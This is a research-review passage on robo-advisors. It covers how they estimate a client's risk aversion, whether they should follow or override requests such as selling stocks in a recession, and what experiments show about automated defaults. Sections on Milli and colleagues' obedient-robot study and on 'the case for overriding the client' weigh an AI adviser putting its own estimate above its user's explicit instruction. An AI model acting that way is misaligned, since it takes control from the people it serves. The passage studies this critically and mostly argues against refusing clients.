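### Designed questions and past portfolios

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the adviser design its own questions. The adviser starts with a list of possible preferences, which can differ in more than one number, such as the weight they give to the worst outcomes. It then offers the client choices for which these preferences lead to different answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that even randomly designed questions identify the client's true preferences as the number of questions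 grows without limit. In simulations, the adviser identified them much faster when it designed questions to distinguish between the possible preferences. The model assumes that the client always chooses the option that best fits their own preferences.

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes in the client's answers. Their adviser repeatedly asks the client to choose between two portfolios. In one example, the first portfolio can lose up to 13 units and the second only 10, but the second is more likely to lose more than 7. A client who mainly fears the worst case would choose the second, and one who cares more about ordinary bad outcomes might choose the first. After each answer, the adviser raises the probability of the candidate risk preferences that agree with it. The adviser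 usually picks the pair of portfolios that best separates the two leading candidates, but sometimes picks a random pair in case it has ruled out the right candidate too early.

Liu and colleagues prove that the adviser's confidence in the right candidate approaches certainty exponentially fast, as long as the client's chance of choosing the better option exceeds 50% by some fixed margin. For a real client, this guarantee is weak. With five candidates, random pairs in 10% of questions and a client who is right 75% of the time, their formula gives no guarantee at 95% confidence until the client has answered about 12 million questions. The proof counts only what the adviser learns from the random pairs, so the method should need far fewer questions in practice. With two candidates that disagree on every question, the majority of 11 answers from the same client would point to the right one about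 97% of the time.

Inverse optimisation estimates risk preferences without asking the investor any questions. It takes portfolios the investor has held and searches for the preferences that would have made those portfolios the best choice. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) applied it to mutual funds to track how the risk preference behind their portfolios changed over time. But nobody knows a real fund's true risk preference, so it is hard to check whether the estimates are accurate.

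Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, simulated investors whose preferences they had set. They estimated risk aversion together with sensitivity to trading costs and a preference for greener investments. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of observed portfolios grows, provided that investors choose exactly the best portfolio and market conditions vary enough. In the simulations, however, the estimate of risk aversion was 4.3 too high on average over 100 trials with 100 portfolio decisions each, and the 95% confidence interval never contained the true value. An error of that size would make an investor with a γ of 3 look like one with 7.3. With the market figures used earlier, the one-period rule would then cut the stock share from 83% to 34%.

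Trading costs make past portfolios even harder to interpret, because an investor who never trades may either like the portfolio or want to avoid the cost of changing it. Cha and colleagues also used real fund prices from 2007 to 2024, but they assumed a risk aversion of 3 and so did not recover any real investor's preference.

| Method | What the client does | What the proofs guarantee | Main conditions |
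|---|---|---|---|
| Alsabah and colleagues | Picks a portfolio in some months | Nearly the best investments in all but a limited number of months | Errors average zero; γ is fixed within each market state |
| *PreFER* | Rates proposals as they come | A rising chance that the client accepts | Errors average zero; γ is the only unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues | Answers designed questions | The right candidate, with unlimited questions | The list includes the right candidate; no mistakes |
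| Liu and colleagues | Chooses between two portfolios | The right candidate, eventually at an exponential rate | The list includes the right candidate; the client is right more often than not |
| Cha and colleagues | Nothing new | The true values, with unlimited data | Past portfolios were exactly the best ones |

### When the estimate conflicts with the client's latest choice

A client's next request may not fit the γ that an adviser has learned for them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this conflict for a robot whose owner gives it orders. The owner knows their own preferences but sometimes gives an order that does not serve those preferences, and serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The robot can obey every order, or it can infer the owner's preferences from all the orders so far and choose the action that best fits its estimate.

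Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as an obedient one, if its model of the owner is right. The robot counts the latest order as evidence and can always obey it, so it departs from the order only when its evidence as a whole favours another action. Obeying every order is best only if the owner never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the owner makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own estimate, although it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

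Suppose an investor's first five choices imply an average γ of 4, with a typical error of 1 in each. The investor then asks for a portfolio that implies a γ of 8, which in the earlier example means cutting stocks from 62.5% to 31.25%. An adviser that averages all six choices raises its estimate only to 4.7 and holds 54% in stocks. This is much closer to the right portfolio than the request was if γ is still 4, but if γ has risen to 8, a $100,000 account has about $22,000 too much in stocks.

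Milli and colleagues assume that the owner's preferences never change, which rules out the second case. If the adviser allows for change, the same kind of inference can support the client's request. If we use Capponi and colleagues' figures for personal shocks and assume that errors follow a bell curve, a four-point mistake is so rare that the odds are between three and four to one that the investor's γ has changed. The adviser should then move much closer to the request or find out what has happened.

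A robot can also lose its advantage if its model leaves out something the owner cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, these robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models added irrelevant considerations were more inclined to obey and still did better than the obedient robot. A wrong assumption about how often the owner makes mistakes did less harm, because one standard estimation method leads to the same actions whatever error rate the robot assumes. An adviser whose model of the client contains only γ leaves out many things, such as a planned house purchase, an insecure job or an objection to owning certain companies.

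Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first several orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, fits its model. If they often do not, it keeps obeying. In simulations with ten initial orders, this improved the results of robots with gaps in their models and did not hurt the others in the long run. The check would not help the adviser in Alsabah and colleagues' model, because any mix of stocks and a safe asset is the best choice for some γ, so each choice taken alone would fit. To find a gap, the adviser would have to ask the client for a reason or offer choices that γ alone could not explain.

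Neither of the two main systems uses its estimate to refuse a request. In Alsabah and colleagues' model, the adviser carries out the client's choice in the months when it asks for one and invests by its estimate in the others. PreFER revises its proposal when the client rejects it. The proofs and simulations support using an estimate to choose a portfolio when the client has given no instruction. To refuse an explicit request, a firm would also need to know that the client's circumstances had not changed and that its model included everything important. It cannot learn either from past choices alone.

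## Following or resisting a client who wants less risk in a recession

Capponi and colleagues also make a case for resisting a client whose request reflects a real change in their attitude to risk. Investors tend to become more cautious in a recession, just when stocks tend to offer more expected return for their risk, so an adviser could improve the client's results by keeping the money invested. Researchers disagree about how much more cautious people become and whether the reward for holding stocks rises. Even if both claims are true and the adviser improves the results, the client may not be better off.

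### How much more cautious people become

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, surveyed clients of a large Italian bank in the summer of 2007 and interviewed 666 of them again in June 2009, after the financial crisis. Both times they asked what guaranteed sum clients would accept instead of an even chance of €10,000 or nothing, a gamble worth €5,000 on average. The typical client would give up €1,000 of that average to avoid the risk in 2007, and €2,500 in 2009. Under the mean-variance rule, the amount someone would give up to avoid a given gamble is proportional to γ, so the 2009 answer implies a γ two and a half times as high. The share of clients who wanted no financial risk at all rose from 16% to 43%. Clients whose risk aversion had risen were four times as likely as the others to have sold stocks at the worst point of the crisis.

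Lost money and insecure jobs explain only part of the rise in clients' risk aversion. Risk aversion also rose substantially among clients who had lost nothing, and it rose as much among public employees and retirees with public pensions as among everyone else. Guiso and colleagues suspect that fear contributed. They showed some students a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*, and these students gave up 27% more than other students to avoid a gamble. The whole effect came from students who dislike horror films. Fear can therefore raise measured risk aversion even when a person's finances have not changed, but the experiment cannot show that fear made the bank's clients more risk averse.

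Experiments with imagined crashes give conflicting results. *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) found that financial professionals who thought about a bust were more fearful and took less risk than those who thought about a boom. *Countercyclical risk aversion* (Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann) found no such effect among students. *On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) also found none in four online experiments with 1,939 people, even in the experiments that did change people's emotions. Its samples were large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in the 2015 study. But its participants stood to win a few dollars and had lost nothing, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when their savings shrink.

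A client may also sell because they expect lower returns. Weber and colleagues surveyed British brokerage customers between September 2008 and June 2009 and found that they took less risk while their measured attitudes to risk stayed the same. Guiso and colleagues, who cite the survey, think attitudes stayed the same because the survey began when the crisis was already under way. If expectations had changed rather than attitudes to risk, an adviser with better information could correct those expectations without changing the client's preferences.

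### Whether stocks pay better in recessions

Lustig and Verdelhan (2012), in *Business cycle variation in the risk-return trade-off*, found that expected stock returns, adjusted for volatility, were much higher in recessions than in expansions in the United States and other developed countries. They considered strategies an investor could have followed, buying or selling shortly after a turning point and holding for up to a year. Whitelaw and Tang (2011), in *Time-Varying Sharpe Ratios and Market Timing*, found that the market's Sharpe ratio is generally low at the peak of the business cycle and high at the trough.

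Stock returns early in a recession are very different from those around the trough, which marks its end. Gomez-Cram (2022), in *Late to Recessions*, found that returns are predictably negative for several months after a recession starts and become high only later, apparently because investors react slowly to bad economic news. A client who asks to sell at the very start may therefore be right, but to profit, the client must also buy back in time. In *Is recession imminent?*, Gomez-Cram explains that economic data can signal when to sell but not when to buy back, and uses sustained upward momentum in stock prices to decide when to return. The size of the gain is uncertain. Alpha Architect's *Late to Recessions*, an investment firm's summary of the research, reports that the strategy raised the Sharpe ratio by 30% compared with holding stocks throughout, but also reproduces an abstract that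 puts the increase at 60%.

Jensen and Lazarus (2025), in *The Cyclicality of Risk and Risk Premia*, raise a more basic problem. The mean-variance rule divides the expected excess return by variance, while the Sharpe ratio divides it by volatility, so the rule can call for fewer stocks even when the Sharpe ratio rises. Suppose that in a recession the expected excess return doubles from 6.6% to 13.2% and volatility rises by half, from 15.5% to 23.25%. The market's Sharpe ratio rises by a third, from 0.43 to 0.57, but variance rises by 125%, so the return per unit of variance falls by 11%. A client with unchanged risk aversion (γ) who held 60% in stocks should now hold 53%.

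Jensen and Lazarus found a similar pattern in American data and in 20 stock markets worldwide. An investor who bought at the lowest point of each recession and held for a year earned a higher Sharpe ratio than in normal times. The return per unit of variance was usually no higher, and often lower, although some American results going back to 1926 showed the opposite. Because nobody can reliably pick the lowest point, Jensen and Lazarus also tested an investor who bought six months into each recession. In the United States, that investor's Sharpe ratio was about the same as in normal times or lower, and the return per unit of variance was lower in eight of nine tests. The case for buying more stocks in a recession is therefore much weaker than the rise in the Sharpe ratio suggests.

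### Changing the share of stocks in a recession

Capponi and colleagues compare clients who all hold 60% in stocks while the economy grows. In a recession they hold 60% × (1 + δ), where δ (delta) is the proportional change in the stock share. A client with δ = −0.3 cuts the share to 42%, one with δ = 0 keeps it at 60%, and one with δ = +0.3 raises it to 78%. An adviser that follows a nervous client chooses a negative δ.

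Their annual figures for the market are:

| | Growth | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stock return | 8.1% | 13.7% |
| Risk-free rate | 1.5% | 0% |
| Excess return | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Volatility | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| Sharpe ratio of stocks | 0.43 | 0.79 |

In the model, an economy that is growing has a 5% chance each month of entering recession, and one in recession has a 10% chance of returning to growth. Recessions therefore last ten months on average and take up a third of the time. The model bases its changes in return and volatility on research by Whitelaw and Tang on the peak of the cycle and the trough that follows, so it in effect applies conditions at the end of a recession to the whole recession. The market's Sharpe ratio rises by 0.37 in the model, whereas Jensen and Lazarus found average increases of 0.10 to 0.22 from the start of American recessions to the end.

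The long-run Sharpe ratio of each strategy is

average excess return / √(average variance within each state + variance between the states).

The second term under the root is there because average returns differ between growth and recession, which adds a little to the overall risk. With a constant 60% in stocks, the average excess return is 0.448% a month and the volatility is 2.80%. The ratio is 0.160 a month, and multiplying by √12 gives 0.555 a year. The same calculation for all three strategies gives these annual figures:

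| δ | Stocks in recession | Average share of stocks | Excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 42% | 54% | 4.6% | 8.7% | 0.525 |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 0.555 |
| +0.3 | 78% | 66% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 0.568 |

Cutting the share of stocks held in recessions lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.030, while raising the share by the same amount adds only 0.013. Each extra percentage point of stocks in a recession adds the same expected return but more variance than the point before. The Sharpe ratio therefore rises more and more slowly, peaking at 0.571 when the client holds about 96% in stocks during recessions. Fixed weights achieve 97% of that maximum. A client who sells all their stocks in each recession gets a Sharpe ratio of only 0.35.

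Capponi and colleagues prove that adding stocks in a recession raises the portfolio's Sharpe ratio only if the excess return rises by enough. Starting from fixed weights, it must rise by roughly the same proportion as variance or more. This condition holds easily with their figures, in which the excess return more than doubles and variance rises by only 25%. It fails in the example with a volatility of 23.25%, where the client would get the best Sharpe ratio by cutting stocks to about 53%. Whether the Sharpe ratio is a reason to resist the client therefore depends on how return per unit of variance changes in a recession, which is disputed.

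### Ten-year results and the extra risk behind them

Capponi and colleagues also simulated the three strategies over ten years, starting in a period of growth:

| Stocks in recession | Average total return | Standard deviation | Return in the worst 5% of cases, at best | Return in the worst 1% of cases, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 74% | 49% | 6.7% | −11.7% |
| 60% | 88% | 59% | 8.5% | −11.8% |
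| 78% | 104% | 74% | 9.1% | −13.4% |

A client who starts with $100,000 and cuts stocks in recessions ends up with about $174,000 on average, compared with $188,000 for a client who keeps 60% in stocks. The client who keeps 60% also ends up with more at the 5th percentile of outcomes and almost the same amount at the 1st percentile. These results support Capponi and colleagues' view that staying invested brings higher returns over time with limited additional risk.

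A client who keeps 60% in stocks can expect to earn 0.82 percentage points more a year than one who cuts to 42% in recessions, but much of that difference comes from holding more stocks. The client who cuts holds 54% on average. Someone who held a constant 53.7% would have the same volatility as that client and could expect to earn 0.26 points more a year. Better timing therefore accounts for about a third of the 0.82 points, and extra risk accounts for the rest. The part due to timing is worth about $260 a year on $100,000, which is close to a typical robo-advisor's fee.

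The ten-year figures rank the strategies differently from the Sharpe ratios. The average return divided by its standard deviation is 1.53 for the client who cuts stocks, 1.50 for fixed weights and 1.41 for the client who adds stocks. This comparison slightly favors the cautious client, because all three averages include the roughly 11 percentage points that a safe investment would have earned over ten years. Without them, the ratios are about 1.30, 1.31 and 1.26, in the same order. The client who adds stocks comes last because good years compound into a few very large gains, which raise the standard deviation as much as losses would. Few clients would complain about that kind of risk, so the lower ratio is a weak argument against adding stocks. But an adviser can reach opposite conclusions about the same strategy by choosing a monthly or a ten-year measure.

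### Better performance and the client's own standard

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the one-period mean-variance rule accounts for how much a particular client dislikes risk, so it can roughly test what resisting a client would be worth. With the market figures above, a client who holds 60% in stocks during growth has a risk aversion (γ) of about 4.6. If γ stays the same in a recession, the rule gives a best share of 100% in stocks, because return per unit of variance has risen by two thirds. If γ also rises by two thirds, to 7.6, the best share remains 60%. The client should sell stocks only if γ rises by more than that. A 42% share is right only if γ reaches 10.9, 2.4 times its earlier value.

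Such an increase is plausible. If γ rose by a factor of two and a half, as the Italian clients' answers about the gamble suggest, the rule would recommend 40%. The match is rough because the question was about a hypothetical prize and the clients' wealth had also changed.

When a client asks for 42%, the adviser may not know whether the client's γ has risen to 10.9 or is still 4.6 and the client is briefly panicking. The table shows the loss in each case on $100,000 over a year of recession, compared with the best portfolio for that γ.

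| Stocks in recession | Loss if γ is really 10.9 | Loss if γ is still 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 42%, as the client asks | $0 | $2,300 |
| 60%, as before | $530 | $1,100 |
| 78%, against the request | $2,110 | $330 |

If these are the only two possibilities, keeping the share at 60% gives a lower expected loss than following the client once the chance of panic exceeds about 30%. Raising the share to 78% is best only when that chance exceeds about 67%. A firm unsure what the client's request means has good reason to prefer keeping the share at 60%.

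But these thresholds depend on the favourable figures for stocks. If return per unit of variance is no higher in a recession than in growth, which is closer to what Jensen and Lazarus found, a client with an unchanged γ should stay at 60%, and a client who is right to ask for 42% has a γ of 6.5. Keeping 60% would then be the better choice only if the firm were at least about 59% sure that the client was panicking.

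A high reward for taking risk may also reflect investors' greater caution rather than a missed opportunity. Somebody has to own every share, so when investors become more cautious, prices fall until the expected return is high enough for them to keep holding stocks. Jensen and Lazarus point out that under the usual one-period rule, the market's return per unit of variance equals the risk aversion of investors as a whole. On that view, the two-thirds increase in Capponi and colleagues' figures implies that the average investor's γ has also risen by two thirds. A client whose caution rises by the same amount should neither buy nor sell. One whose caution rises by more should sell to someone whose caution rises by less, and the higher expected return compensates the buyer for taking on the risk. This reasoning assumes that prices adjust properly, but the predictably negative returns that Gomez-Cram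 found in the first months of recessions suggest that they do so only after a delay.

### Recognising a recession in time

The adviser in the model knows at once when a recession begins or ends. In practice, the National Bureau of Economic Research dates American recessions only in retrospect, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Worried About a Recession?* (2026) explains. US economic growth was 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, 0.5% in the fourth and 2.0% in the first quarter of 2026. An adviser that saw only the fourth-quarter figure might have concluded that a recession was starting.

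According to Morningstar's *Can economists help investors avoid recessions?*, economists have usually been late to predict recessions, and stocks had already lost an average of 7.3% after inflation in the 12 months before their forecasts. Some investors watch the yield curve instead. It inverts when short-term government bonds yield more than long-term ones, which has often preceded a recession. But Fama and French (2019) concluded in *Inverted Yield Curves and Expected Stock Returns* that inversions do not give investors good reason to fear low stock returns.

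Capponi and colleagues expect that their main conclusion would hold if the economic state were hidden, and it would, but the effects would be much smaller. Suppose the adviser detects every change in the economy six months late. Its recession signals are then right only 58% of the time. With the same market figures, an adviser that raises the share of stocks to 78% on these signals gets a Sharpe ratio of 0.557, barely above the 0.555 for fixed weights. Cutting the share to 42% gives 0.540, compared with 0.525 without the delay. The delay therefore removes almost all the benefit of adding stocks in a recession and about half the harm from cutting them.

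The model also leaves out the market moves that often accompany a change in the economy. Capponi and colleagues note that if stocks drop as a recession begins, a client who then sells has bought high and sold low, which strengthens the case for resisting. If the drop is likely to come after the recession has begun, the adviser has a reason to follow the client and hold fewer stocks for a while. They also warn that an adviser that misjudges the state of the economy may fail to act in the client's best interest. Fixed weights avoid this risk because the adviser does not need to know whether there is a recession.

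### The case for following the client

In Capponi and colleagues' model, clients really do become more cautious in a recession, so a client who asks for fewer stocks for that reason is reporting their preference correctly. An adviser that refuses the request replaces that preference with one for higher returns, which the client does not have.

Even with the favourable figures above, stocks do worse than cash in about 21% of years spent entirely in recession. A client who loses a job in one of those years may have to sell at a low price, whatever the ten-year average return. Clients also lose trust in software faster than in a human adviser after the same mistake, and Capponi and colleagues think this makes it harder for a robo-advisor to go against a client's wishes. Clients who close their accounts after a loss miss the long-run gain that was supposed to justify going against their wishes.

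John Stuart Mill set out a limit on this kind of interference in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagined someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may pull the person back, because they do not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worth taking, and the bystander should do no more than warn them. A client who wants to sell faces an uncertain danger, since selling will probably cost money but may not. A robo-advisor also has time to warn the client, because it can send a message in seconds.

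Most investment professionals seem to take a similar view. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports a poll of 644 readers of its newsletter, in which 66% said firms should never limit clients' trading in response to market events without permission. Another 19% would allow such limits when the firm believed they were in the client's best interest, and 15% would allow them only in an extraordinary situation. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll may not represent the profession.

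### The case for overriding the client

The best argument for an override is that fear distorts the client's judgement. Chicago Booth Review's *Which Is Scarier, a Horror Film or a Financial Crisis?* (2013) describes the fear that followed the crisis as an obstacle to smart investment choices. If a horror film can raise measured risk aversion by 27%, some of the caution people report in a crisis probably has little to do with their finances or goals. Many people would not want a decision about retirement savings to depend on that kind of caution. The client may also regret having sold if the fear passes in a few months.

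Economists who defend paternalism often assume that each person has stable preferences underneath such errors. But Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that psychology gives little reason to believe in a rational agent inside each person whose wishes would emerge once the errors were removed. If they are right, a client's fear may be part of how they value a possible loss, and the γ they would have when calm is not their true one. An adviser that "corrects" the client would then be choosing between two of the client's moods. The client may still have a view about which mood the adviser should follow, and the firm can ask.

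In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin used the story of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be released. The sailors resist his wishes at the time but follow his earlier, considered instruction. A robo-advisor could similarly ask clients during a period of growth whether it should delay or refuse their requests to sell in a recession. This would answer the objection of the 66% in the poll, because the client would have given permission.

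Advance consent has limits too. Odysseus knew what the Sirens would do to him, but a client in a good year may badly misjudge how a recession will feel or affect their income. The instruction would need an exception for a lost job or an urgent need for cash, and a frightened client would have a reason to claim one. Advance consent also fits poorly with Capponi and colleagues' game between the client's present and future selves, in which the calm client has no more authority than the frightened one.

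A firm that overrides clients for their own good should do so consistently. CFA Institute recounts a television discussion in which the presenters asked whether a firm that protects clients from selling in a sharp fall should also protect them from buying in a sharp rise. The bias in the model runs in both directions, so a firm that resists only requests to sell corrects it in one direction and needs a separate reason for not correcting it in the other.

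### The case for fixed weights

Capponi and colleagues recommend a middle course in which the adviser encourages the client to keep the same portfolio mix throughout the business cycle. In their calculations, a fixed mix gives nearly the highest Sharpe ratio available, requires no forecast and suits a client whose caution rises about as much as the reward for holding stocks. Most robo-advisors already take this approach, since firms that invest for the long term generally avoid changing portfolios in response to the economy.

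How the adviser keeps the weights fixed matters as much as the weights themselves. If the client asks for 42% and the firm leaves the account at 60%, it has overridden the client, even though it has changed nothing, unless it explains its reasons and the client agrees to stay at 60%. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a middle option in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). They argue that an organisation often cannot avoid influencing people's choices, because something has to happen when people do nothing, and that it may pick the default that leaves them better off as long as they can easily choose otherwise. A robo-advisor fits this description if it rebalances to 60% unless the client changes the setting, but not if it hides the setting or makes the client wait for weeks.

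To persuade clients, Capponi and colleagues suggest showing them statistics like those from the ten-year simulations. These can mislead clients if the firm leaves out the context. A client who sees only the average returns of 74% and 88% will probably think that selling in recessions gives up 14 percentage points of return for nothing. The client might decide differently after learning that most of the gain is compensation for extra risk, that the simulation assumes high stock returns from the first month of a recession, and that other research finds losses early in recessions. The firm can also ask what has changed in the client's life, which the simulations can't show. Some clients will understand all this and still want 42%, and the firm then has to either follow the request or override it.

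## When clients may overrule the adviser: a British experiment and French savings plans

Most clients can change the adviser's default, ignore its recommendation or close the account. An experiment in Britain and account records from France and the United States give some idea of how often they do so and what it costs them.

### Three versions of the same market

Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in Britain in 2022 for a study that included a ten-week investment market. One group would invest without an adviser. The second would receive a recommended portfolio every week but would have to make the investments themselves. For the third, software would invest in the recommended portfolio each week unless the participant overruled it (default implementation). About 80% of each group registered for the market, so the offer of an adviser did not make people more willing to invest.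 The market had 742 participants: 256 without an adviser, 242 with advice only and 244 with default implementation.

Each participant began with £50 of experimental money and could change the portfolio once a week. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the value of their portfolios. The return on each asset depended on which of three equally likely states came up that week:

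| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10% | −10% | −10% | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | +180% | −90% | −90% | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | −90% | +180% | −90% | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | +20% | +20% | −64% | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash that loses value to inflation, though it does so much faster than real cash. B and C return zero on average, so nobody could expect to finish with more than £50, and the adviser could help only by reducing expected losses. The average final portfolio was worth £19.22.

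Holding unequal amounts of B and C is a mistake for anyone who dislikes risk, because each pays off when the other fails. Nobody should hold D, because a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C beats it in every state, gaining 23% in the first two and losing 58% in the third. Many people would miss this, since D does better than any other single asset in two of the three states.

How much to keep in asset A depends on the person's risk aversion, γ. Lambrecht and colleagues measured it before the market opened by asking each participant to choose one of five gambles. They assumed a utility function in which γ describes attitudes to proportional gains and losses, so their values do not exactly match the γ in the mean-variance rule.

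| Gamble chosen (even chance of each payment) | Assigned γ | Recommended share in A, weeks 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| £0.95 or £0.95 | 3 | 93% |
| £0.80 or £1.13 | 2 | 89% |
| £0.70 or £1.30 | 0.8 | 76% |
| £0.40 or £1.80 | 0.2 | 19% |
| £0.05 or £2.08 | 0 | 0% |

The fifth gamble pays slightly less on average than the fourth and is riskier, so people who choose it appear to enjoy risk, but the researchers treated them as indifferent to risk.

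### The value of the adviser

Because final account values ignore how much a person dislikes risk, Lambrecht and colleagues used certainty equivalents instead. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person values as much as a given gamble. For each week, they calculated the certainty equivalent of £1 in the participant's portfolio and of £1 in the best portfolio for that participant's γ. They then multiplied the ten weekly values together:

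loss = £50 × (product of the ten best values − product of the ten actual values).

From the fourth week on, for a participant with a γ of 0.8, a pound in the best portfolio is worth as much as a certain 91.3p a week later, while a pound in asset A is worth 90p. The difference is slightly smaller in the first three weeks. Over all ten weeks, the best plan is worth about £19.50 and holding only A is worth £17.40, so staying out of the market costs this participant about £2.10.

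The results favoured default implementation on almost every measure:

| | No adviser | Advice only | Default implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Investors holding only A in week ten | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Rebalancing that improved the portfolio | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| B and C held in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
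| Investors who visited the platform in week ten | 36% | 42% | 56% |

Default implementation reduced the average loss by £7.45 compared with having no adviser. Advice alone accounted for £4.63 of that, and implementing it automatically added £2.82. Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the additional reduction to overcoming inertia, since participants who received only advice often did not bother to make small adjustments.

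The groups differ most strikingly in the share of people who held only A, the cash-like asset, but the design partly explains this. The software never recommended putting 100% in A, so a participant who accepted every recommendation could not end up holding only A. The 0.4% who did is one person. In the other two groups, all the money started in A, so some of the people who held only A at the end may never have moved it.

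For cautious participants, leaving the market also did little harm. Someone with a γ of 3 who held only A for all ten weeks would lose about 55p compared with the best plan, which keeps 93% or more in A. If the same person put half the money into B for just one week and otherwise followed the plan, the loss would be about £6. The adviser probably helped these participants mainly by keeping their risky holdings small and balanced. Staying invested matters much more for people with little aversion to risk. Someone with a γ of 0.2 would lose about £8.40 by holding only A for ten weeks.

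Lambrecht and colleagues warn against applying the amounts to real markets, which have fees, trading costs and many more assets. The direction of the results is more likely to carry over, especially the finding that people often don't follow good advice when doing so takes effort.

### What counts as a mistake

In this experiment, the researchers set the probabilities, calculated the best portfolio for each γ and measured losses against it. Any departure from the recommended mix therefore counted as a mistake, even if the assigned γ did not fit the participant. The γ came from one choice between gambles worth about £1 each, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that such tasks give less stable results than people's descriptions of themselves. Some participants who overruled the software may have been correcting its estimate of γ.

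Other departures were mistakes whatever the person's γ. One participant emailed the researchers to say that D was clearly the most attractive asset and that they would overrule the software from then on. The default group still lost £2.55 on average, entirely because some people overruled the recommendation, but that figure includes both mistakes like this and changes that may have suited the people who made them.

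Participants with default implementation also moved further from the recommendation after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. Lambrecht and colleagues measured this distance as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and recommended shares. It averaged about 0.09 among those who visited the platform, and a bad week added 0.05. For an account that starts at the recommended shares, moving 16% from one asset to another produces a distance of about 0.05. The measure doesn't distinguish moves into safer assets from moves into riskier ones, so these participants may have become more cautious or tried to win their money back. In the advice-only group, bad weeks had no clear effect.

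The adviser in the experiment followed the preference it had measured and never refused a request. The results therefore support default implementation as a way to give people a portfolio that matches their own answers, but they provide no evidence that people are better off when an adviser rejects those answers. A firm could use the same kind of default to keep frightened clients at 60% in stocks, but the benefit would depend on whether 60% was right for them, which the experiment assumed.

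### Consent or inertia

In the last week, 44% of investors with default implementation did not visit the platform. Lambrecht and colleagues report that 34% of those who did visit came to depart from the plan, while the rest only checked or confirmed the portfolio. If that split held in the last week, about 19% of all investors in the group changed the recommendation and 37% looked at it and kept it.

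The 37% gave some sign of agreement. The 44% are harder to interpret. They had joined voluntarily, knew that the software would invest for them, and were reminded every week that they could choose for themselves. This is a kind of consent to the arrangement, but much weaker evidence that they approved of the portfolio in any particular week.

Members of the advice-only group received the same recommendations as the default group, but they made an improving change in only 40% of weeks. If they did nothing, their portfolios drifted, whereas people in the default group followed the adviser by doing nothing. Most likely, many people in both groups had no strong view or did not think the decision worth the trouble, so the difference in their behaviour is poor evidence that one group agreed with the advice and the other disagreed.

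A firm should therefore infer very little about a client's γ from the fact that the client kept a default. Inertia would also keep clients in a portfolio that served the firm's interests better than their own, or in a fund that the firm had automatically enrolled them in. To find out whether clients agree with a default, the firm can occasionally require clients to choose without one, and compare their choices with the holdings of clients who kept it.

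### French employees who kept control

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a service in which doing nothing had the opposite effect. In August 2017 a large French asset manager introduced a robo-advisor for employee savings plans, in which workers invest part of their pay in funds that the employer offers. Employees answer questions about their risk aversion, financial knowledge, age and time horizon, and the software proposes a portfolio. If the employee accepts, the software makes the initial trades. If the portfolio later drifts too far from its target, the software only sends an email, and the employee must log in and approve the correction.

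By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the service and some 190,000 had started the procedure, but fewer than 15,000 had subscribed. Subscribers may differ from other employees in ways that also affect their returns, so Bianchi and Brière compared them mainly with employees who had started the profiling process but then declined, whom they call "robo-curious". Brière's employer, Amundi, supplied the data, which run from January 2016 to June 2021.

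Subscribers paid more attention to their savings, logging in 0.28 more times per month against an average of once a month. They received an alert in 8.6% of months. Because the researchers knew the rule behind the alerts, they could work out when each curious employee would have received one and compare the two groups in those months. An alert raised a subscriber's chance of rebalancing by 29 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 10% among curious employees. It also brought the share of stocks about four percentage points closer to its target, when the average gap was 6.2 points. Curious employees who rebalanced in those months tended to end up further from their original mix.

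Comparing subscribers with the curious, who saw a recommendation but turned it down, is more convincing than comparing them with everyone else. The two groups behaved similarly before the alerts, and a personal event that led someone to subscribe is unlikely to coincide with each later alert. But because the curious had rejected the recommendation, they may have been less willing to act on emails from the firm.

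The effects on risk and return are less certain. Subscribers increased their share of stocks by three percentage points, from an average of 22%, and their returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year compared with the curious. The extra stocks alone cannot explain this, since three more points of stocks would add only 0.2 points a year at the 6.6% annual excess return that Capponi and colleagues assume for periods of growth. Bianchi and Brière attribute much of the rest to rebalancing. To isolate it, they looked at 1,295 curious employees whose share of stocks was already within five points of the recommended share. Subscribers still earned about 1.2 points a year more than this group.

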